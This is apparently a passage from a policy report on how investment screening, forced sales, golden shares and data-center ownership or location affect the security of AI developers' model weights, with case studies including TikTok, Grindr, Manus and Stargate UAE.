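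The largest fine, $60 million in 2024, went to T-Mobile, an American phone company that Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls. T-Mobile signed its agreement in 2018 to win approval for a merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021 and did not report some incidents promptly. It concluded that this had harmed national security. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger that affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. It said the data never left the law enforcement community, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024).

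Neither CFIUS nor T-Mobile has said that anyone at Deutsche Telekom saw the data. A wholly American company could have made the same mistake during a merger, so the case is weak evidence about whether foreign owners respect their agreements. It is better evidence about enforcement, since the fine came three years after the breach and equaled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. CFIUS has since raised its maximum penalty for a breach to the largest of $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the violator's stake. For a multibillion-dollar stake in an AI developer, that maximum would be a serious deterrent if CFIUS were willing to impose it.

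Two other cases from 2024, in which CFIUS does not name the companies, are more worrying. In one, the majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left the company without a security director or a working security committee. The company paid $8.5 million. In the other, the parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, so the foreign buyer might have gained access to them. They paid an $18 million fine, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary.

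CFIUS also closes some cases with a letter instead of a fine, as it did for one company that failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. It usually reserves these letters for first, accidental breaches that did no harm, so the decision may have been reasonable, but a first accidental breach at an AI developer could expose the model weights.

Treasury officials told GAO that most violations are minor, such as a late report, and usually happen while a company is still setting up its procedures. They also said they had trouble counting violations, because agencies keep records differently and one reported violation can turn out to be several or none. Their view is therefore an informed impression without a reliable count behind it, and it covers only the violations that somebody finds or reports.

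All CFIUS members must agree before it imposes a fine. GAO found that they had no written process for reaching agreement, and officials blamed this for delays. GAO's follow-up found that by April 2025 the Treasury had drafted a process but the committee had not adopted it. CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025. Pillsbury cautions that this does not prove there were none, and with half as many inspections, a drop in enforcement would not mean that companies were complying better.

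### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The American government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for $14.1 billion in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the deal in January after CFIUS members failed to agree on conditions. President Trump ordered a new review and then approved the deal. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion and keep U.S. Steel's headquarters and production in the United States. The golden share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain steps, including closing plants and moving jobs abroad.

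Trump personally controls these powers while he is president. Under any other president, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to PublicSource. In a letter to the company, Trump (2025) delegated the veto to a Commerce Department undersecretary and appointed a lawyer from the department to the board.

The government used its new power within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop operating in November, though it planned to keep paying them, according to Fortune (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company that Trump would use the golden share, and it dropped the plan without any court action or fine. The White House later confirmed the threat, Transport Topics reported. The veto protects Granite City only until June 2027, according to S&P Global, although the share does not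 expire.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a move abroad, the publication of model weights or a contract to run a model in a foreign state's data center. A veto works well on these decisions because, like the closure of a steelworks, they are hard to hide. It can't stop an employee from copying the weights or a board observer from passing on notes, because neither would seek the government's approval first.

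The Harvard Law Review comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* supports the golden share as more flexible than fixed rules, because the company can try to persuade the government not to use each veto. It also argues that courts would probably uphold the arrangement. But this flexibility also attracts lobbying. The Granite City dispute was about an American plant and its workers, with no suggestion of spying. A president with a similar veto over an AI developer might use it to protect jobs or to punish the company for a political disagreement.

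### Grindr

In January 2016 Kunlun, a Chinese games company, paid $93 million for about 60 percent of Grindr, an American dating app used mainly by gay men. It bought the rest by early 2018 for another $152 million. Kunlun did not notify CFIUS, and the law did not require it to.

Reuters reported in 2019, citing former employees, that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans on Grindr, including private messages and HIV status. Such information could help a spy agency blackmail an official or a soldier. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused it. Under pressure from CFIUS, Kunlun agreed in May 2019 to sell Grindr within about a year. Pandya counts Grindr among the deals in which presidents intervened, but CFIUS secured the agreement to sell without a presidential order.

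Kunlun sold Grindr in June 2020 for about $608 million, roughly two and a half times what it had paid. The buyers were American investors, although Reuters found that some people involved had business ties to Kunlun. The sale ended Kunlun's control of the database but could not guarantee that no copy remained in Beijing. A foreign government could also have bought some of the same information without owning the app. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that advertising networks had offered Grindr users' locations for sale since at least 2017.

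Most of the delay came before CFIUS acted. This could happen again, because a private Chinese company buying a similar app today might not have to file in advance either. CFIUS now searches for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for filings on nine.

### Newport Wafer Fab

Newport Wafer Fab, in Wales, was Britain's largest chip factory. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, Wingtech, already owned 14 percent and bought the rest in July 2021 for a reported £63 million. Britain's new screening law took effect in January 2022 but covered deals completed since November 2020. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent. Vishay, an American manufacturer, bought the factory in March 2024 for $177 million, or about £140 million.

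The ministers' reasons are more relevant to AI than the factory itself. Newport mostly made simple silicon chips, which were not especially secret. In the order, ministers said Nexperia might restart work at the site on compound semiconductors, which use materials other than silicon and have military uses, and so gain know-how that could undermine British capabilities. They also said the factory's location could give Nexperia access to expertise at neighboring companies.

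On that account, the main danger lay in work that had not yet begun, and a sale could still prevent it. The sale did not erase anything that Nexperia's managers had learned in Newport over almost three years. Nor did it put the factory back in British hands, since ministers accepted an American buyer. (Nexperia later became the subject of a separate dispute between the Netherlands and China.)

### TikTok

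In November 2017 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, for a reported $1 billion. It merged the app into TikTok the following year. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. Courts blocked a separate order that would have banned TikTok, a proposed deal with Oracle and Walmart was never completed, and the Biden administration did not enforce the sale order while it negotiated.

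ByteDance offered a set of safeguards called Project Texas and said it would spend $1.5 billion on them. Oracle, an American software company, would store American users' data and inspect TikTok's source code. A separate American unit, with directors approved by CFIUS, would control access to the data. ByteDance also offered to let the government shut the app down if the company broke the agreement.

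TikTok started building Project Texas without waiting for approval, but in June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported, from leaked recordings of internal meetings, that employees in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. That December, ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data while trying to find the source of leaks. These disclosures made the company's promises harder to trust, although TikTok could reply that Project Texas was unfinished.

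The government turned the proposal down mainly because it did not think it could verify compliance. TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, and Oracle estimated that a full review would take three years. By then engineers would have rewritten much of the code. Model weights are similarly hard to check, because an inspector can't tell whether somebody has planted a hidden behavior by reading billions of learned numbers.

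In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The Court relied on the danger that China could collect data on some 170 million American users, and did not decide whether the fear of covert propaganda would have justified the law by itself. After returning to office, Trump postponed enforcement five times.

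The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each took 15 percent of a new American joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and other investors hold the rest. The law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20 percent or more, so ByteDance's share is close to the largest it could keep. Trump praised the buyers as "Great American Patriots", and the Senate Banking Democrats contrast that description with MGX's stake.

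Control of the recommendation algorithm, which decides what each user sees, is still split. The joint venture runs the American version in Oracle's cloud and retrains it there on American users' data. ByteDance reportedly still owns the underlying technology and licenses it to the venture. It also kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses. The 2024 law forbids the venture to cooperate with ByteDance in operating the algorithm, and members of Congress from both parties questioned whether a license violates that ban. The law leaves the decision to the president, and Trump had already declared in September 2025 that the deal complied.

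The result resembles Project Texas with different shareholders. Oracle still guards the data, and a separate American unit still runs the sensitive parts. ByteDance can no longer appoint most of the directors, which is an improvement. But Oracle now owns part of the company whose data it guards, so it has more to lose from reporting a problem than an independent monitor would.

### Manus

The one case that involves an AI company was a Chinese intervention. In March 2025 Butterfly Effect, a Chinese startup, released Manus, an agent, or program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website. Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, led a $75 million investment in the company that spring. The U.S. Treasury reportedly asked whether the investment broke America's outbound investment rules, which limit what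 Americans may fund in China. By summer the company had moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore and laid off most of its employees in China, a kind of move journalists call "Singapore washing".

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. It said no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Those promises answered American concerns but confirmed China's concern that it was permanently losing a promising product and the people who made it.

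China's Commerce Ministry had planned to check Meta's purchase of Manus under its technology export and outbound investment rules, but the April 2026 order had a different legal basis. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, said China's security review for foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and told the parties to unwind it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). By June 12 Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*.

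Manus told its users in August 2026 that it would operate independently again and would delete some users' data from December 29, 2025 onward, the date it gave for Meta's purchase. The deletion would run from August 23 to 24, and affected users could save their files on August 23 and restore them on August 25. Manus called this part of the separation and said it had to comply with regulations "in specific parts of the world", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). Deleting the files from Manus's accounts does not show whether Meta kept copies, and it does not erase what Meta's engineers had learned.

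China could apply pressure even though it had no authority over Singapore's company register or Meta's headquarters. The engineers had developed Manus in China, so officials could treat the sale as a transfer of Chinese technology. China's review rules also cover indirect investments, so they can apply to a business with roots in China even if its parent company is in Singapore. Meta was also exposed because advertisers in China provided about 11 percent of its revenue in 2024, although its social networks are blocked there.

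China's strongest leverage was probably over the founders, who are Chinese citizens. The press reported in March that the authorities had barred the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Meta had bought Manus largely for its team, which was worth much less if its leaders could not travel. The United States has no comparable leverage over most founders, because American law gives officials no general power to keep people in the country while the government reviews a deal.

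### What a sale cannot take back

The table compares the four forced sales. Time is measured from the original purchase to the date the remedy took effect. For Manus, that is the date by which Meta had cut its ties.

| Case | Years from purchase to remedy | What the owner could have copied | Price | Did the stated risk end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr | 4.4 | Messages, locations and HIV status of millions of users | Bought for about $245 million, sold for about $608 million | Partly: access ended, but copies may remain |
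| Newport Wafer Fab | 2.7 | Manufacturing know-how | Bought for about £63 million, sold for about £140 million | Mostly: Nexperia lost the site before the feared work began |
| TikTok | 8.2 | American users' data; ByteDance already had the algorithm | Musical.ly cost about $1 billion; officials valued the joint venture at about $14 billion | Partly: ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent and reportedly licenses the algorithm |
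| Manus | 0.5 | Code, user data and the team's methods | Bought for more than $2 billion; refund terms not public | Partly: Meta lost the company but not what it had learned |

An investor can make money on a forced sale. Kunlun made a large profit on Grindr, and Nexperia sold Newport for about twice what it paid, not counting its spending on the factory. An investor that expects to recover its money and keep whatever it has learned has little reason to fear a forced sale. ByteDance may be an exception, since $14 billion looks like a low price for the American business of such a popular app.

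China also enforced its order much faster than the United States or Britain did. Meta cut its ties within about seven weeks of the April order. Nexperia took almost 16 months to sell after Britain's order, and ByteDance took more than five years after the American one. China could move faster partly because Meta had owned Manus for only four months and did not fight the order in court. A slower process gives owners a fair hearing, but it also gives a dishonest owner more time to copy what it has to give up.

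A delay in forcing a sale matters less for a factory than for model weights. Nexperia could not keep Newport's machines after selling them, and a late sale still returned most of what the government wanted to protect. A terabyte file of model weights takes a little over two hours to copy on a connection of one gigabit per second. An investor with access could therefore copy the weights on the first day and would still have the copy whether the government ordered a sale after six months or eight years.

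A forced sale protects models that don't exist yet. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every six months and a foreign owner secretly copies each one. If the government removes the owner after six months, the owner gets one or two models. If removal takes 4.4 years, as it did with Grindr, the owner gets eight or nine. A late sale is still worthwhile, because old weights lose much of their value once better models come out. Training methods, which no order can erase from engineers' memories, stay useful longer because a developer builds each new model partly on what it learned from the last.

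Forced sales work better against the other harms that Moran describes. An owner that sells can no longer cut off customers or keep a spy on the board. Screening officials who worry mainly about these harms can therefore act late. If they worry about weights and know-how, they need to act before the investor gets access, for example by forbidding the developer to share technical information until the review ends. CFIUS can already impose interim conditions during a review, and did so for two deals filed in 2025. It can't do this for a deal it hasn't heard about, which is a good argument for compulsory filing when a foreign investor would get technical access to a frontier developer.

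### How to test whether conditions hold

Nobody outside the government can say how often foreign owners break their agreements. CFIUS publishes the number of agreements and some of its fines, but not how many possible breaches it investigated or how many serious ones it found. It could publish those figures by year and type of breach without naming any company.

It should also choose some inspections at random. Visits to the riskiest companies catch more offenders, but random visits are needed for even a rough estimate of how common breaches are overall. If inspectors visited 40 of the 234 agreements at random and found no serious breach, up to about 15 could still have one, at the 95 percent confidence level, even if the inspectors missed nothing. Several years of random visits would narrow that range.

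A more direct test is possible for AI developers. The security officer could place a unique false detail in each of several technical files that a foreign investor has no right to see. If one of these details later turned up at the investor or a sister company, officials would know which file had leaked, and access logs could help show who had opened it. Finding none of them would be weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, since a careful thief might never use the false details.

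Agencies would also need a comparison group, because employees of wholly American developers leak secrets too, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed. If random audits found unauthorized disclosures as often at developers without foreign investors as at developers whose foreign investors are under conditions, the conditions would seem to be working, and the government would have more reason to tighten security at all developers than to force foreign investors to sell.

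## Does it matter who owns the data center?

A data center can have half a dozen owners. An investment fund might own the land and building, a utility the power lines, a leasing company the chips, and a cloud company the software that divides the machines among customers. An AI developer rents the machines and stores its model weights on them. The danger from a foreign owner depends on which parts it owns and on who can log in to the machines or enter the building.

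### What each owner can do

| Layer | What its owner can see or copy | What its owner can switch off or take | What limits the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Visitors, deliveries and, with keys to the server rooms, the machines | Can lock out a tenant or refuse to renew a lease | Locked cages, the tenant's own guards, long leases |
| Power | Electricity use, which may show when a large training run is under way | Can cut the supply | Backup generators, a second supplier |
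| Chips | Little without passwords, unless it can tamper with the machines | Can repossess leased chips | Encryption, lease terms |
| Cloud service | Potentially anything its administrators can open, including weights in use | Can suspend a customer | Keys that only the tenant holds, two-person approval, access logs |
| Tenant's AI service | Users' questions and the model's answers | Can cut off its users | Contracts, privacy law |
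| Weights | The whole model | Can delete its own copies but not a thief's | Few copies, limits on outgoing data |

Encryption protects model weights best when they aren't in use. A data center owner that removes a disk from a server can't read the encrypted weights on it, but the server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. Newer chips offer confidential computing, which is meant to prevent even the cloud company's administrators from reading that memory. Before the tenant renting the server sends the decryption key, the server produces a signed report showing that its hardware is genuine and that it runs the approved software. A tenant that keeps its keys in another country can stop sending them, which prevents the servers from loading the model after a restart.

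Physical access weakens this protection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys used to sign the reports, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including in systems with Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs time alone with an open server, which a landlord's maintenance staff could get if the tenant did not guard its own room.

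The rules on who may work on a data center's systems can matter more than the owner's nationality. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft, an American company, had relied on engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Americans with security clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to recognize harmful ones. Microsoft ended the practice after the report.

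### Global Switch

Australia's Defence Department stored data at a Sydney site owned by Global Switch, a London-based data center company. In 2016 a consortium led by the Chinese steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang paid A$4 billion for 49 percent of the company, and by 2019 Chinese investors owned almost all of it, according to iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry*.

Australia's defence department insisted that its landlord could not access the data. Moriarty (2021), the department's top official, said the government had full operational control of access, with guards, cameras and sensors at the site and a Defence security center watching for intrusions. The foreign investment board had also imposed conditions on how the site operated. But Hastie (2021), then assistant defence minister, told parliament that the arrangement would never have happened if he had been making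 the decisions.

Defence began planning its exit in 2017 and meant to be out by 2020, at a cost of up to A$200 million, according to iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years*. It removed its most sensitive data in May 2020, but the rest was hard to move, so it extended its lease and left by June 2024. The departures of four other agencies cost A$115 million, according to documents released under freedom of information law and reported in iTnews' *Home Affairs, ASIC, ACMA leave Global Switch data centre* (2022). Four months after Defence left, the Australian fund manager HMC Capital agreed to buy the Sydney site for A$2.12 billion (Allens, 2024).

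No public evidence shows that the Chinese owners saw any Defence data. If the official assurances were right, Australia spent the money on a risk that its access controls already covered. The slow exit is more useful evidence because it shows how much time a hostile landlord would have to make trouble. The government needed about seven years to move out, even though it had plenty of money and the landlord was willing to extend the lease.

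### MineOne

In Wyoming, the American government worried about a data center's proximity to a military base rather than its tenants. In June 2022, MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought 12 acres within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which has nuclear missiles, and built a cryptocurrency mine on the land. The company did not notify CFIUS, which investigated after a public tip.

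In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. The Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024) attributes the order to the site's closeness to the missiles and to foreign-made equipment that might help with spying. CFIUS had decided that no agreement with MineOne would be effective and verifiable. A Las Vegas bitcoin miner and a local economic development group were soon competing for the property, according to CoStar's *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm*.

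Dozens of other Chinese-owned crypto mines remained in the United States (Rowe, 2024, *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming*), so MineOne was probably shut down because it was near the missiles. Mining computers also hold little worth stealing, so the case is a poor guide to the risk to model weights. However, the order also immediately barred MineOne from physical or remote access to the machines, except as needed to comply, and a similar ban would suit an AI data center. Without one, an owner given 120 days to sell could copy a great deal in the meantime.

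### Aligned

Sovereign wealth funds once mostly held passive shares, but many now want long-term infrastructure investments that give them control, according to Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026). MGX's purchase of Aligned Data Centers with its partners is one of the largest examples. The deal closed on July 21, 2026, Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced. Aligned has 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America, with more than 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

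The buyers include the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX founded with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. The partnership's main financial backers include the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The sellers were funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group, so Aligned already had foreign involvement before the sale.

Aligned mostly leases out space, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own machines. Its owners could put pressure on a tenant over a lease or let someone into a building, but owning the building doesn't give them the tenant's passwords. The existing managers are staying, the headquarters will remain in Dallas, and the buyers have promised Aligned operational independence. CFIUS could review the purchase because Aligned was an existing American business. The closing announcement doesn't include MGX's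 share of the company or any conditions from CFIUS, so outsiders can't tell whether MGX could replace the managers or whether anything would stop it.

### American chips in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the project's consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion. Khazna, a G42 company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

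The preliminary chip agreement that accompanied the campus plan divided the chips by owner, though all would go to the same country. The Senate Banking Democrats note that G42 was to get a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year, and most of the rest were for American companies operating there.

The first approvals were much smaller. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, G42's chips would use roughly 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity planned for the campus's first two buildings.

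The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing them so that other buyers would know what to expect. Publishing them would also let outsiders check whether they address the real risks, for example by limiting who may enter the server rooms and requiring someone to count the chips.

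The July 2026 easing of export controls removed the license requirement for G42 and for American companies in the Emirates, including Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return. The United States gave up a convenient source of leverage, because it usually attaches conditions to licenses, although other agreements may still bind G42.

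G42 plans to become an American company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026). That would give American courts and regulators more power over the company. But the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could seize them.

### Location or ownership

Legal title can give owners little protection abroad, as Western aircraft owners found in 2022. They had leased hundreds of planes to Russian airlines, and sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine required them to end the leases. Russia let its airlines re-register the planes at home and keep flying them, and many owners spent years pursuing insurers for their losses. A host government could treat chips the same way, whether they belonged to Microsoft or G42.

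A data center's location also affects who can attack it. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's military named Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops, as a potential target. American ownership did not protect Amazon's data centers and may have made them more attractive targets.

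Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country. They are also considering air defenses and underground sites, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. An attacker would find it harder to destroy many sites at once, but each would need its own guards and inspections.

The best argument for putting ownership first is that spying by an owner is harder to detect than seizure by the host state. If soldiers take over a data center, the developer will notice and can withhold its encryption keys, which leaves the host state with valuable chips but probably without a usable model. A landlord has an ordinary reason to be in the building every night and could tamper with machines for years before anyone noticed. An owner may also have to obey its home government. American law can compel a cloud company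 under American jurisdiction to hand over data it stores abroad. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so Beijing could give orders to the Chinese owner of a data center in Virginia.

For chips and continuity of service, a data center's location looks like a bigger risk than its ownership. If Aligned's owners wrongly locked a tenant out of a building in Virginia, an American court could order them to open it and the police could enforce the order, but neither could do much about a lockout in Abu Dhabi.

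For protecting model weights, who has access matters more than location or legal ownership. Australia says it controlled access to its data in a Chinese-owned building, while Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain American military systems. Ownership still matters somewhat, because an owner can often change who has access. A foreign company that runs the machines needs much closer screening than one that only collects rent.

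### Headquarters tests and rented chips

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 based access to chips on both location and ownership. Companies in the United States and 18 close partner countries got the easiest access, but only if the company and its ultimate parent both had their headquarters in that group. Most other countries, including the Emirates, faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were largely shut out.

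Under this rule, a G42 data center in France would not have had the same access as a French company's, because its parent company is in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft could have built in Abu Dhabi outside the Emirati cap with a special approved status. It would have had to keep at least half of its controlled computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and the partner countries combined. It could have placed no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

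A headquarters test is a crude way to measure ownership. It would generally miss a foreign fund that owns 15 percent of a cloud company, because the fund is not the parent company. A company can also move its headquarters without moving its machines or changing its main shareholders.

After abandoning the diffusion rule, Commerce fell back on a narrower test from 2023. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a company almost anywhere if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In the Gulf, Commerce began approving companies by name, so access came to depend more on officials' judgment of the buyer and less on a formula.

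None of these tests covers a customer who rents the chips. If an exporter ships chips to a Japanese cloud company with a Japanese parent, the sale passes the headquarters test. The cloud company can then sell computing time to a Chinese developer, whose engineers log in from China, train a model and download its weights. The chips never leave Japan or change owners, and the developer keeps the weights even if the cloud company later closes its account. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that China's Tencent had gained access to about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company.

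To stop this, regulators have to look at who uses a data center as well as who owns it. A cloud company could check who controls each large customer and report unusually big training runs. The license requirement that Commerce introduced in November 2026 for Singapore and four other countries restricts the supply of hardware instead.

### Bills and rules in Washington

The United States has no single law on data center security. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes a collection of rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains. The Commerce Department can restrict technology and services from adversary countries, and had said it was writing rules specifically for data centers. By June 2026 it had not published a draft, and the law firm could not tell whether the department still intended to.

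Bills pending at the time would have given regulators more power over remote access to chips. The House had passed one of them, the Remote Access Security Act, in January. Other proposals would raise the civil penalty for an export violation to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case. They would make the rules on chips and their users harder to evade but would not limit who may own a data center.

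The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, comes closer to an ownership rule. It covers investments that could give China, Russia or four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. In one of the rule's examples, a fund from such a country pays for a new American data center that will store health records, in return for a majority stake. The investment may go ahead only if the parties meet federal security requirements. The rule can cover new construction that CFIUS may be unable to review, but it does not protect model weights and normally would not apply to a Gulf fund.

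### Testing what a landlord can reach

A developer could test whether a landlord can steal weights. It would load a decoy model, as large as a real one and with the same protection, onto machines in a working data center. One team would get the landlord's building keys, maintenance shifts and control of the power, but no passwords. Another would get a cloud administrator's account, and a control group would start from outside with neither. Each team would have 90 days to copy the decoy out of the data center undetected. The landlord team would need permission to open servers, because attacks like TEE.fail depend on physical access.

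If the landlord team did no better than the outsiders at several sites, barring foreign investment in data center buildings would do little to protect weights. If the landlord team did as well as the administrators, governments should screen landlords as strictly as cloud operators. The result would probably depend on the tenant's precautions, so the developer should repeat the test with and without its own guards in the server room.

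Measuring a landlord's power to deny service requires a different test. The developer could shut down one site without warning its engineers and time how long they took to restore full service elsewhere. A hostile landlord would have little leverage if this took a few hours, but a great deal if the developer had no spare capacity and had to wait for a new building.

At the Gulf sites, American inspectors could count the chips against delivery records, check that only tenants held the encryption keys, and compare the access logs with the list of people allowed in. They should make the same checks at American-owned sites in both Virginia and the Emirates. If the faults were concentrated in the Emirates regardless of who owned the sites, location would be the main problem. If they were concentrated at G42's own sites, the case for restricting its ownership of data centers would be stronger.

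## What does screening cost?

Screening makes some investors pay fees and wait for approval. It also deters harmless investors. A company with fewer possible buyers or backers is worth less to its founders and shareholders, and an AI developer that raises less money may build data centers more slowly. Managers who no longer fear a takeover may also run their company worse.

The fees are the smallest of these costs. CFIUS charges nothing for a declaration and at most $300,000 for a notice, which is the fee for deals worth $750 million or more. Delay is more expensive. A developer that borrows $1 billion at 8 percent for 90 days while waiting for an investor's money pays about $20 million in interest.

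### What the annual figures leave out

CFIUS received 207 notices in 2025 and investigated 114 of them. The cases it closed during investigation took 83 days on average, not counting government shutdowns, which paused its deadlines for more than 120 days in total. Companies withdrew 61 notices but refiled 51, usually because they needed more time to consider the committee's conditions. They abandoned seven deals over security concerns and three for commercial reasons. CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices (12 percent).

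Kirkland & Ellis thinks bad outcomes are a bigger concern now than at any time since the 2018 reform, partly because presidents decided four cases in two years. Filers withdrew 31 percent of notices in 2022 and 29 percent in 2025, so the trend in withdrawals is less clear.

| | United States, 2025 | Britain, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 207 notices, 140 declarations | 1,324 notifications |
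| Closer investigation | 114 notices | 60 deals |
| Cleared under conditions | 15 notices | 8 deals |
| Blocked or unwound | 2 deals | 1 deal |

The British figures come from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Britain gets more filings because it requires them in 17 sectors, even from British buyers. Its final orders fell from 17 to nine in a year while filings rose almost 16 percent, so companies now make about 147 filings for every order, up from 67. British officials took an average of 11 working days just to accept a filing, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), while CFIUS took three to four. The British government has proposed requiring fewer filings for AI but more for data centers.

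Neither country's figures include investors who never filed. An investor may drop a deal after a lawyer's warning, invest in another country instead, or give up a board seat to avoid review. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that screening costs little. If screening deterred every investor whose approval was in doubt, the approval rate would be close to 100 percent.

European data suggest that screening can stop far more deals by deterring investors than by prohibiting deals outright. In *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna (2025) compared cross-border venture deals before and after European countries began screening particular sectors, using unscreened sectors and countries as controls. They estimated that screening prevented about 2,000 deals between 2007 and 2022, while investors made 7,200 in the screened sectors. That is a loss of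 about 22 percent, although EU governments prohibited only about 1 percent of deals in 2022. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers left the pandemic years out of their statistical tests, and it includes deals by dangerous investors as well as harmless ones. But some of the screening was plainly excessive, such as Austria's review of a Japanese company's purchase of Playbrush, a Viennese startup that makes electronic toothbrushes for children.

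### Takeovers after the American and French reforms

Godsell, Lel and Miller studied the 2007 law that strengthened CFIUS after the Dubai Ports World dispute. They compared 61 industries that CFIUS considered important to national security with other industries from 1990 to 2016. After the law, the yearly chance that a foreign buyer would take over a company in a sensitive industry fell by about half a percentage point relative to other companies. That is a large drop, since the average yearly chance of a takeover in the sample was 2.1 percent. Takeovers by American buyers did not change, so the financial crisis probably does not explain the result. An earlier version of the research estimated that shareholders lost 3.12 percent of the companies' market value, or about $60 billion, according to Miller's university, SMU (2020).

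In 2014, after General Electric bid for the energy business of the French company Alstom, the French government gave itself a veto over foreign takeovers in five more sectors, which included about 30 percent of listed French companies. Frattaroli (2020), in *Does protectionist anti-takeover legislation lead to managerial entrenchment?*, found that the protected companies became less likely to be takeover targets and lost market value compared with unprotected ones.

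Frattaroli then looked for signs that managers had taken advantage of their protection from takeovers. Investment, employment, wages and profitability had not changed. Boards had raised the share of chief executives' pay that came in stock and options by 8.4 percentage points, perhaps to keep them disciplined when a takeover was less of a threat. He therefore attributes the fall in value mainly to lost takeover premiums, the amount a buyer pays above the market price. Godsell found that protected American companies invested less efficiently after the 2007 law, which is consistent with managers feeling safer. The evidence on entrenched managers is mixed, but data from both countries show fewer takeovers and lower share values.

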